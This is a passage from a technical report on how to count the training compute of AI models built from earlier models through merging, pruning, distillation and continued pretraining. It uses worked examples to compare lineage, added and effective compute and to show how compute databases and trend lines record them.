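2. It trained six copies of the result on example answers, each for a different area such as code, mathematics or safety, and merged them.
3. It trained six copies of the merged model with reinforcement learning, again one for each area, and merged those.
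4. It trained the second merged model further to improve its style and fit with human preferences.

The lineage consists of the base run, the instruction training, twelve specialist runs and the final training, each counted once. Suppose the base and instruction training took 100 units of compute, and each later run took 1. Lineage compute is then 100 + 12 + 1 = 113 units. Adding up the parents' totals at each merge would count the first 100 units six times after the first round and 36 times after the second, giving 3,643 units.

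Cohere chose the proportions of each merge by hand through trial and error, and tracked 500 evaluation measures. It also built merges that left out one specialist at a time, to find any that harmed the others. Cohere says that merging takes little compute and that evaluation is the bottleneck. None of that testing counts toward the lineage's training compute, because running a model on a test does not train it.

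### Pruned models

After removing layers or hidden units, a developer usually trains the pruned model further to repair the damage, so the count again has one term for each size of the model:

C = 6 × N_parent × D₁ + 6 × N_child × D₂

N_parent and D₁ are the parent's parameter count and training tokens, and N_child and D₂ are those of the smaller model. The first term is counted in full, even though only some of the parent's parameters survive, because the surviving weights were trained inside the full-sized network and the parameters the developer later removed helped to shape them. Whether the smaller model still benefits from all that training is a question of effective compute.

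The inherited compute is often much larger than the compute added afterward. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes Minitron 8B, which NVIDIA cut down from Nemotron-4 15B, the model it also used in its upcycling experiments. Calculated with the parent's exact size of 15.6 billion parameters, the inherited compute is 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP. NVIDIA retrained the resulting 8.3-billion-parameter model on only 94 billion tokens, which added 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.6% of the inherited compute.

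Counting only added compute would make Minitron look very efficient. It scored 63.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, while Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model of similar size, scored 54.7% after training on 3.8 trillion tokens. Training Nemotron-3 8B took about 40 times Minitron's added compute, but only about a quarter of Minitron's lineage compute.

Published comparisons can mix the two counts. A table by Walsh and colleagues lists 6.7 × 10²² FLOP for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1 8B. It lists 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the parent, so the smaller model's figure can only cover training after the pruning. The lineage compute of Llama 3.2 1B is about 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twelve times the listed amount. The table does include the parent's compute for Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. By lineage, Llama 3.2 1B took more than 20 times as much training compute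 as OLMo 2 1B, but the table's figures imply that it took only about twice as much.

Pruning can also destroy much of what the parent learned. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes how NVIDIA cut Llama 3.1 8B down to about 4 billion parameters in two ways, by narrowing all 32 layers or by removing 16 of them. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after retraining on about 94 billion tokens and further fine-tuning, the 16-layer version kept only 49% of the original performance on school mathematics problems and 34% on a programming test. The researchers call this result only suggestive because the model differed from those in their controlled experiments in several ways. The 16-layer version's lineage compute is still at least the parent's 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

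### Ministral 3

The French company Mistral made its Ministral 3 models by pruning in a cascade. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company cut Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion and trained the result on sequences of about 16,000 tokens. Mistral then trained one copy of this intermediate 14B checkpoint on longer sequences to make the finished 14B base model, and pruned another copy to start the 8B model. It repeated the process to get from 8B to 3B.

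The 8B model therefore inherits the short-sequence training of the 14B model but not its long-sequence training. The 3B model inherits the short-sequence stages of both larger models. If P is the parent's compute, and S and L are the short and long stages at each size, the counts are:

- 14B: P + S₁₄ + L₁₄
- 8B: P + S₁₄ + S₈ + L₈
- 3B: P + S₁₄ + S₈ + S₃ + L₃

Unless the long stage of the 14B model was unusually expensive, the smallest model has the highest lineage compute.

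Mistral says it trained the models for between 1 and 3 trillion tokens. One plausible reading is that the total grew by about 1 trillion at each size, because the company describes the cascade as a single pass through the data with pruning along the way. On that assumption, and leaving out the long stages, the 14B model adds 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to the parent's compute, the 8B model 1.3 × 10²³ and the 3B model 1.5 × 10²³.

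The inherited compute is harder to estimate. Walsh and colleagues gave no compute figure for any Mistral model because the company had not disclosed its token counts. Each trillion tokens of the parent's training took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the 3B model's inherited compute exceeds its added compute if the parent trained on more than about 1 trillion tokens. The parent almost certainly did, since Mistral says it trained the 14B model for much less time than the parent. If the parent trained on between 5 and 15 trillion tokens, the inherited compute is between 7 × 10²³ and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The width of that range is several times the total compute Mistral added in the cascade.

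The 14B base model almost matched its parent on MMLU (79.4% against 81.0%) and beat it on mathematics (67.6% against 55.8%). The 3B model also beat the parent on mathematics, but it scored only 59.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, against the parent's 79.3%. Mistral calls the process a form of continued pretraining with pruning, and the mathematics scores suggest that the new training did more than repair the damage from pruning.

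### The boundary with distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a teacher model. The teacher may supply finished text or, in the more direct form that Mistral used, its probabilities for every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. If the student starts from random weights, the teacher's training is not part of the student's lineage.

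When pruning is combined with distillation, the same model can be both parent and teacher. The student inherits the parent's weights, so the parent's training compute counts in full. The compute used to run the parent as a teacher counts as part of the new training, but the parent's own training is counted only once.

An invented example shows how much the starting weights matter. A large model takes 100 units of compute to train, and a smaller one then receives 5 units of training.

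| How the smaller model starts | Teacher during its training | Lineage compute, without the teacher's work |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The large model | 5 |
| Pruned from the large model | None | 105 |
| Pruned from the large model | The large model | 105 |
| Pruned from the large model | Another model | 105 |

The teacher can add substantial compute because it runs a forward pass on each token to produce probabilities. A full count of the new training is therefore (6 × N_student + 2 × N_teacher) × D. Mistral used the 24B parent as the teacher for all three base models. Per trillion tokens, the teacher's passes took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is just over half the compute used to train the 14B student itself, the same amount as for the 8B student, and 2.7 times the amount for the 3B student.

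Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's passes, but not its training if its weights stay fixed. They would count the passes because a teacher's probabilities are specific to the model in training and hard to reuse. This is true when the student writes the text and the teacher grades it, but less so when the teacher reads a fixed set of documents, because the developer could store its probabilities and use them to train other students. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the unsettled problems, so an analyst should report the teacher's passes on a separate line.

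Mistral's experiments give some support for leaving out the teacher's original training. Mistral found that a stronger teacher did not produce a stronger student during pretraining, so the compute used to train a teacher is a poor predictor of what the student gains. Mistral also used a different teacher, Mistral Medium 3, when it fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. The Ministral models contain none of that teacher's weights, so its training is not part of their lineage.

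Developers who want one model with the skills of several specialists can merge the specialists' weights or train a single student on their output. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* compares the two methods. In the earlier example, with a 10-unit base and two 2-unit specialists, merging gives a lineage of 14 units. Training another copy of the base for 1 unit, with the specialists as teachers, gives 11 units plus the compute used to run the teachers. This second count excludes the 4 units used to train the specialists, even though the developer trained them in both cases and the two models may perform equally well.

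## Estimating how much of the inherited compute still benefits the model

Lineage compute assumes that an inherited operation benefits the model as much as a new one. Testing this assumption requires comparing the model with one trained from scratch. Published results range widely, from cases where the parent's training keeps nearly all its value to cases where part of it makes the new model worse.

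### Comparing with a from-scratch curve

The loss curve of a single baseline run gives only a rough estimate of effective compute, because an unfinished checkpoint has a higher loss than a finished run that used the same compute. A better curve uses several from-scratch runs with the same model size and recipe but different compute budgets, with the learning rate lowered at the end of each run. The model's effective compute is the budget at which this curve reaches the model's loss. Benchmark scores can replace loss, though they are noisier.

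The share of the parent's compute that still counts is then

retained share = (effective compute − added compute) / inherited compute

Suppose a parent model took 10 units of compute to train, and a developer trained it further with 4 more. If a model trained from scratch needs 11 units to reach the same loss, the retained share is (11 − 4) / 10, or 70%. A share of zero means that the developer could have reached the same loss from random weights with the added compute alone, as in the break-even case for upcycled models. A negative share means that starting from the parent gave a higher loss than starting from random weights would have with the same added compute.

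Small errors in loss become large errors in compute because the curve is flat. On the InfiX-V1 curve, where loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.0597), a 1% error in loss becomes an 18% error in compute. With that error, the from-scratch budget in the example above could be from 9.3 to 13 units, and the retained share from 53% to 90%.

### Scaling laws for transfer

The first widely used formula for the value of inherited training measured it in data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained OpenAI models of many sizes on English text and fine-tuned them on program code in the language Python. For each one, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found

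D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ characters

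Pretraining was therefore equivalent to about 475 times as much Python data as the model saw in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues give a figure of about 1,000 in their illustration of this case, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two here.

Although the multiplier is 475, 140 million characters is only 0.6% of the 24 billion characters of text used for pretraining. The comparison is rough, because models can pass over the same data several times and a model this small can absorb only a limited amount. It still shows that a parent model can save a developer a great deal of scarce data even when very little of the parent's compute is retained.

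The benefit also shrinks as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, so the multiplier falls from 475 to about 72. Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python data was plentiful, pretraining made their smallest models worse than models trained from scratch. They called this effect ossification, and it persisted even with 10 to 100 times as much data as such a model can normally use. But they had tuned their settings for training from scratch on English, and didn't investigate whether better settings would have removed the effect.

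For counting compute, the formula's main gap is that it has no term for the length of pretraining. It gives the same answer for a parent trained on 10 billion tokens and one trained on 10 trillion. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, added one, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters:

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, G is the transfer gap, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but G stays the same, so beyond some point more pretraining hardly lowers the loss on the new task. If G is large, most of a long-trained parent's compute has little value for that task, even if it is useful for others.

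Liew and Kato tested Barnett's form against others in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, using more than 450 training runs on models of up to 1 billion parameters. A law that Liew and colleagues had previously found for upcycling fitted better in every setting. Under that law, the longer the parent was trained, the more slowly it learns from each new token. For continued pretraining on mathematics, the law's typical prediction error was 0.0017, compared with 0.0033 for Barnett's form. For models doubled in size by stacking layers, the errors were 0.0028 and 0.0077 respectively.

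In Barnett's law, a better-trained parent keeps the same proportional advantage however long the second stage lasts, whereas in Liew and Kato's the advantage fades, so the retained share depends on the length of the second stage as well as on the parent. Liew and Kato's law also predicts that longer-trained parents eventually produce worse models. They looked for this crossover by training a small stacked model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs was too large to confirm it.

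### Continued pretraining that nearly matches retraining

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that a model can keep almost all the benefit of its inherited compute. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues trained a model with about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, then on 300 billion more, mostly from SlimPajama. They compared it with a model trained from scratch on all 600 billion tokens mixed together. Both models have a lineage compute of about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, so any difference between them comes from the order of the training.

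| Training of the 10-billion-parameter model | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| SlimPajama only | 2.08 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Both mixed, from scratch | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With 5% replay in the second stage, the continued model's loss came within 0.02 of full retraining. The gap was also 0.02 for a model with 405 million parameters. In a harder test, the smaller model continued training on German text with 25% replay. Its average loss was 1.75, the same as for a model trained from scratch on English and German together.

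A developer who already has the parent therefore gets nearly the same model with half the new compute. Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise this saving, which reduces added compute but not lineage compute.

Even so, a gap of 0.02, about 1% of the loss, may not be negligible when converted into compute. On the InfiX-V1 curve, the continued model would be worth about 500 billion tokens of mixed training instead of 600 billion. Subtracting the 300 billion new tokens leaves 200 billion of the parent's 300 billion, a retained share of about two-thirds. This is only a rough guide, because the curve comes from a different model. But in the table, adding all of SlimPajama to the Pile lowered the loss on the Pile by only 0.03, so 0.02 could represent a good deal of training.

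The result also depends on how the developer continues training. Without replay, the model's average loss was 1.99, the same as before the second stage, even though lineage compute had doubled. Forgetting on the Pile had cancelled the gains on SlimPajama. Testing only on SlimPajama would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the continued model did better there than even the fully retrained one. Measuring effective compute only on new material can therefore miss the forgetting of older abilities.

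The best amount of replay depends on the purpose. When half of the second stage was replay, the 405-million-parameter model matched full retraining on average, with a loss of 2.35, and the German version slightly beat it, at 1.73. Both were worse on the new material than versions with less replay. Ibrahim and colleagues also point to two larger models whose developers used similar methods, including a DeepSeek model that continued training for 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. Those cases show that the methods work at scale, but neither has a comparable model trained from scratch, so they can't be used to estimate the share of inherited compute that was retained.

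### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it for ten months while the game and the training program kept changing. At each major change, the team converted the old network into one that fitted the new design and, as far as possible, played the same way. The team called this "surgery" and did it more than twenty times. One change, to a new version of the game, came eight days before the championship match.

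The team then trained a second system, Rerun, from random weights, using the final design and settings throughout. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days (each is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Rerun must have matched OpenAI Five before reaching that win rate, so OpenAI Five's effective compute was less than a fifth of its lineage compute.

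Much of OpenAI Five's training used settings that the team later improved, and that compute would have been inefficient even without surgery. Rerun benefited from everything the team had learned, and Berner and colleagues say it could not have existed without the first run. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that inherited weights lose four-fifths of their value. Measured against a from-scratch run with the original settings, OpenAI Five's effective compute would probably have been much higher.

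OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which was still improving when the team stopped training it. This is separate evidence that the inherited weights held OpenAI Five back, and more training from those weights apparently would not have closed the gap.

Surgery was still a sensible choice. Rerun took two months, so Berner and colleagues estimated that restarting after each of the 20 major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10. The ratio of effective to lineage compute describes the finished model, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the developer should have started again.

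### When longer pretraining makes a model harder to adapt

More pretraining can also leave a parent less useful to build on. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on science questions. Its overall performance after fine-tuning was similar to that of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens.

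By the 6ND formula, training on the last 700 billion tokens took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Lineage compute includes all of it, although this training made the tuned model worse. The usual way of finding effective compute does not work here, because it assumes that more training always lowers the loss, and training on 1.5 trillion or 3 trillion tokens leads to the same result. The natural convention is to use the smaller budget, since the result required no more training than that. The parent's effective compute is then half its actual compute.

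To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured the damage. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise hurt it. Early in training, the base model improved faster than this sensitivity grew, so the model with added noise improved too. Later, the sensitivity grew faster, and the model with added noise got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern. A lower rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

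The harm is far from universal. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on image tasks kept rising with longer pretraining, while some of its language scores fell. The same parent can therefore have a high retained share for one purpose and a negative one for another.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace much of the problem to the end of pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate. They measured how much a small random change to the weights altered each model's predictions. For two models whose developers held the learning rate steady and then lowered it, this sensitivity stayed flat during the steady phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting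 after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

If that explanation is right, a developer could avoid some of the harm by starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, or by fine-tuning more gently, and the parent's compute would regain some of its value. But it probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. Liew and Kato also found that the benefit of a long-trained parent faded when they continued from a checkpoint saved before the rate fell. Rofin and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

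### Proposed allowances for fine-tuning, reuse and expansion

A regulator can't wait for a from-scratch comparison of every model, so it might use fixed allowances instead. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose three:

- **Fine-tuning:** count it towards a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several.
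- **Model reuse:** allow for savings of up to about 10-fold when a developer uses an earlier model to train a new one.
- **Model expansion:** allow for savings of 20% to 76% when a developer enlarges an existing model.

They warn that the estimates of savings come from experiments "not explicitly designed to measure them". This limitation matters more for some estimates than for others.

Pistillo and Villalobos derived the 15% figure from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data, not from a fine-tuning experiment. They estimated that loss in that study varied by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2% to be statistically convincing. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is compute, a 2% improvement needs 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute. That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up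 to 15%.

This is the smallest amount of ordinary pretraining that would produce a detectable change. It depends heavily on the exponent. With the InfiX-V1 curve's exponent of 0.0597, the same calculation gives an increase of about 40%. It is also a poor guide to fine-tuning on selected data, which can change a model far more per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

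The rule is nevertheless practical, because it exempts the many small fine-tunes that no regulator could track. Its drawback is a sudden jump at the boundary. If the threshold is 10 units and the parent model used 9, a model made with 14% more training still counts as 9, although the total is 10.3. With 16% more, the developer has to count all 10.4. A parent that receives 15% more training reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if it started at about 8.7 × 10²⁵, so Pistillo and Villalobos's suggestion that the rule would bring models of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP within that threshold doesn't follow. The European Union's guidelines use a higher figure, one third of the original compute, to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on duties of its own.

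The 10-fold allowance is based on examples of three techniques, but none of the examples measures how much a language model gains from inherited weights. For the first technique, distillation, the examples include TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and Orca, which used about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT. A student's size doesn't measure its training compute, and comparing a student with its teacher doesn't show how much compute it would take to train an equally good model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one comparison of distilled and ordinary models, in which the best distilled ones performed as well with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving rather than a 10-fold one.

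The other examples come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents guide a new one, and in one experiment the new agent reached the same performance in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation reuses earlier agents more broadly. The reported savings are 10- to 15-fold for matching the earlier agent but only 2- to 5-fold for surpassing it. Developers usually want a better model than their last one, so the lower range is more relevant.

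All these savings also leave out the compute used to train the earlier model. If a teacher took 10 units of compute to train and a student matches it with 1, the student used 90% less, but the two together used 11 units. When a model inherits weights, the lineage total already includes the parent's compute, so also applying a 10-fold allowance would count the same benefit twice. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the legal threshold tenfold for models built from earlier ones, which makes sense only if the count leaves out the earlier model's compute.

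The range for expansion has better support, because it comes from experiments in which researchers enlarged a trained network and compared it with one trained at full size. The table gives results that Pistillo and Villalobos cite for two methods, LiGO and Mango. A fractional saving of s means that each unit of compute had the effect of 1 / (1 − s) units.

| Method and model | Reported saving | Work done per unit of compute |
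|---|---|---|
| LiGO, GPT2-Medium (text) | 22.5% | 1.3 |
| LiGO, BERT-Base (text) | 44.7% | 1.8 |
| Mango, BERT-Base (text) | 39.2% | 1.6 |
| Mango, GPT-Base (text) | 59.9% | 2.5 |
| Mango, DeiT-B (images) | 76.4% | 4.2 |

The top of the range comes from an image model, and the highest figure for text in the table is about 60%. All five models are tiny by current standards. The lower end agrees with the saving of about 20% for InfiX-V1. As with distillation, the result can depend on whether a study counts the smaller model's training. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, that training took only 1% of the total compute, so counting it made no difference. If the smaller model had been trained on trillions of tokens, counting its training could reverse the result.

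A single allowance also can't fit every case. Using one means assuming that every enlarged model is more capable than its compute suggests, but a model grown from a long-trained parent is often less capable.

### When effective compute is usable

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than training compute, but much harder to measure. They argue that a first filter for regulation should use a metric that is easy to measure early, which favours a plain count of operations. The evidence on inherited compute supports them, since the share that still benefits the model varies with the task, the length of the new training and details such as replay.

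Developers are in the best position to use this method. A company that has trained many models with one recipe already has a from-scratch curve and can easily place a continued or enlarged model on it. Researchers can do the same for small open models with published data and checkpoints. The estimate is most reliable when the model falls within the range of the curve, when its training data is similar to that of the from-scratch models, and when the test covers old abilities as well as new ones. Even then, the result should be a range for a named test and recipe, listed beside the lineage total.

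An outside auditor would have to reproduce much of that work. Checking a single point on the curve means training a model from random weights, which for OpenAI Five took two months and a fifth of the original compute. Smaller runs use less compute, but the auditor would then have to extrapolate from them, and a 1% error in loss can shift the answer by 18%. The auditor would also need the developer's data and training settings, which companies rarely release.

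A developer could also change the estimate of effective compute without stating anything false. Choosing a more efficient reference recipe lowers the estimate, because that recipe reaches the same loss with less compute. Choosing a test on which the inherited training helps little also lowers it. Auditing lineage compute, by contrast, requires only the parent's identity and the records of each run, and the auditor can check the arithmetic without training anything.

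## Recording inherited compute in databases and trend lines

A database can make it easy to look up a model's ancestry and the compute used in each training run, but only if it stores inherited and added compute separately. People who later add up the totals or fit a trend line to them rarely go back to the technical reports to separate the two.

### What to record

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 shows what a complete entry needs. DeepSeek made this programming model in 2024 by further training an unfinished version of DeepSeek-V2. The figures come from *Compute-intensive models*, a copy from about March 2025 of Epoch AI's entries for the largest models.

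| What to record | Entry for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
|---|---|
| Parent | DeepSeek-V2, intermediate checkpoint |
| Branch point | After 4.2 trillion of V2's 8.1 trillion tokens |
| Inherited compute | 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Added compute | 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, for 6 trillion tokens |
| Lineage compute | 1.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Method | 6ND with 21 billion active parameters |
| Uncertainty | One range for inherited compute, another for added compute |

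The branch point is the easiest of these to leave out. Without it, a reader would add the compute for the 6 trillion new tokens to V2's full training compute and get 1.78 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 38% too high. Subtracting V2's total from the programming model's total would give about a third of the true added compute.

A database entry for a merged model needs to list more than one parent. DeepSeek later merged the programming model with the chat version of V2 to make DeepSeek-V2.5. In its note on that entry, Epoch AI adds 8.2 trillion tokens for V2 and 6 trillion for the programming branch to get 14.2 trillion. This counts the 4.2 trillion tokens that both parents share only once. But the reasoning is in free text, which software can't easily use.

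A more robust design would give each stretch of training its own row and have each model's entry list the rows that contributed to it. The DeepSeek-V2 family would need three rows: V2's first 4.2 trillion tokens, its last 4 trillion, and the programming branch's 6 trillion. V2's entry would list the first two, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's the first and third, and V2.5's all three. The total for any model or group of models would then be the sum of its rows, with each row counted once.

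### Epoch AI's fields

Epoch AI's *Records* defines the training compute field as a model's total, "pretrain + finetune". Because this total includes the compute used to pretrain the base model, the field is close to lineage compute. Two other fields hold the base model's name and the fine-tuning compute, so readers can recover both counts if an analyst fills in all three. The 2025 entry for DeepSeek-R1, for example, lists DeepSeek-V3 as the base, 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning and a total of 5.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

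Most entries are less complete. In the June 2026 copy, 1,429 of the 3,731 models had a figure for training compute, 709 had a base model and only 260 had a figure for fine-tuning compute. At least 449 entries therefore listed a base model but no fine-tuning compute. Epoch AI added the fields for base model and fine-tuning compute in November 2023, according to the change log in its *Epoch Database Guide*, so some of the gaps may be in entries that analysts wrote earlier.

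When a database entry omits fine-tuning compute, readers can sometimes recover it by subtracting the base model's compute from the total. The entry for AI Singapore's SEA-LION V3 70B, which was trained further from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, has a total of 8.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an empty fine-tuning field. Subtracting Llama's 7.93 × 10²⁴ leaves 8 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the compute of the two training stages in the notes. The subtraction works because the analyst calculated the total with the same Llama figure that the database uses elsewhere.

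Subtracting a parent model's total from its successor's fails when the two totals come from different methods. The 2025 copy lists V3 at 4.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from chip time at an assumed 30% of peak speed, whereas the 6ND formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. If someone added V3.1 with the formula's total of 3.5 × 10²⁴, it would appear to have taken less compute than V3, even though that total includes the compute inherited from V3.

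Rounding can have the same effect. Google fine-tuned Flan-PaLM from its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. Flan-PaLM's entry gives a total of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while PaLM's total is 2.527 × 10²⁴. Subtracting PaLM's total from Flan-PaLM's gives a negative number, although according to the note, Flan-PaLM's compute is 0.2% greater than PaLM's. Small amounts of added compute therefore need a separate field.

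The training time field leaves out the time spent training an already published base model, even though the compute field includes that model's training. Multiplying a derived model's training time by its number of chips and their speed therefore estimates only the added compute, so a large gap between that estimate and the recorded total is not an error.

Epoch AI's confidence ratings for its entries correspond to 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. A single rating suits a model trained from scratch, but inherited compute and added compute can be known with very different precision. NVIDIA made its Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B with 96 hours of training on one processor, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. That number is fairly certain, but it is tens of thousands of times smaller than the parent's total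 and much smaller than the parent's margin of error.

An error in the parent's figure also passes to every model built from it. If the estimate for V3 is twice the true value, R1's total is too high as well, though the ranking of the two doesn't change. Treating the errors as independent would make the order of closely related models look far less certain than it is. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a republished version of the dataset, has columns for lower and upper bounds on training compute and one for post-training compute. Bounds on the added compute alone would make it easier to compare related models.

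### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Epoch AI classifies training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way, or if the developer clearly used a pretrained model in a separate phase of training. A long continued-pretraining run can meet the second condition even if nobody involved would call it fine-tuning. Three programming models in *Compute-intensive models* had such runs, and analysts recorded each one differently.

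| Model | Further training | Base model field | Fine-tuning field | Training compute field (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 70B | 1 trillion tokens | Llama 2 70B | 4.2 × 10²³ | 1.26 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 6 trillion tokens | DeepSeek-V2 | Empty | 1.29 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 5.5 trillion tokens | Empty | Empty | 1.07 × 10²⁴ |

The training compute field holds lineage compute for the first two models, but only added compute for Qwen2.5-Coder. Its parent, Qwen2.5-32B, is listed separately at 3.51 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the lineage total should be about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the recorded figure. Alibaba wrote in its report that the model was "built upon the Qwen2.5 architecture", which may explain the omission, since a reader could take this to mean a new model with the same design.

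The inconsistency also affects later entries. The entry for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025, lists Qwen2.5-Coder 32B as the base but gives a total of 3.51 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as for the general Qwen2.5-32B. Either the total is too low, or it is roughly right and the entry probably lists the wrong base.

Whether training on 5.5 trillion tokens counts as pretraining matters only because the label determines which fields an analyst fills in. A database avoids this problem if analysts record the added compute for every model that starts from existing weights, whatever its developer calls the training.

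### Adding up the models in a family

Google's PaLM family shows how far a sum of lineage totals can overstate the compute a developer used. Google trained PaLM from scratch and made three models from it: Minerva, by training on mathematical and scientific text; U-PaLM, by training briefly with a different objective; and Flan-PaLM, by training on instructions.

| Model | Released | Added compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Recorded total (10²⁴ FLOP) |
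|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.527 | 2.527 |
| Minerva | June 2022 | 0.214 | 2.742 |
| U-PaLM | October 2022 | 0.004 | 2.530 |
| Flan-PaLM | October 2022 | 0.006 | 2.500 |
| Sum | | 2.75 | 10.30 |

Google used about 2.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train these four models, but their recorded totals add up to nearly four times as much. Totals for a company, a country or a whole industry should therefore be sums of added compute. The dataset must also include the base model, because the three later models account for less than a tenth of the training compute.

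Summing added compute also attributes training to the developer that did it. The total for TigerBot-70B, a model from the Chinese company Tigerobo, is 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, of which about four-fifths is Meta's training of Llama 2 70B. Including the whole figure in a total for China would count American training as Chinese, and including it in a world total alongside Llama 2 70B would count Meta's training twice.

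Estimates of spending have the same problem. Epoch AI compared the Chinese company MiniMax's compute spending between October 2024 and September 2025 with the training compute of the models MiniMax released in 2025, mostly using figures from Epoch AI's own database. Such a calculation should count a base model shared by two releases only once and exclude any base model the company trained before the period.

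### Repeated points in a trend line

Analysts usually estimate growth in training compute by plotting the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. If every release gets a point, a base model with many updates affects the line more than one with none.

Suppose a company trains a new base model each year, using four times as much compute as the year before. It then releases three separate updates of the newest base, each with 2 units of further training.

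| Release | Year | Added compute | Lineage compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Base B | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Base C | 2 | 160 | 160 |
| First update of C | 2.25 | 2 | 162 |
| Second update of C | 2.5 | 2 | 162 |
| Third update of C | 2.75 | 2 | 162 |
| Fitted growth per year, all six releases | | 0.5-fold | 2.9-fold |

A line through the three base models gives the true growth rate of 4-fold a year. With all six releases, lineage compute appears to grow only 2.9-fold a year, because the updates add a flat stretch at the end. Added compute appears to halve every year, even though the compute of the company's base models is growing as fast as before. Switching from lineage to added compute is the right correction when summing compute, but it makes this estimate of the trend less accurate.

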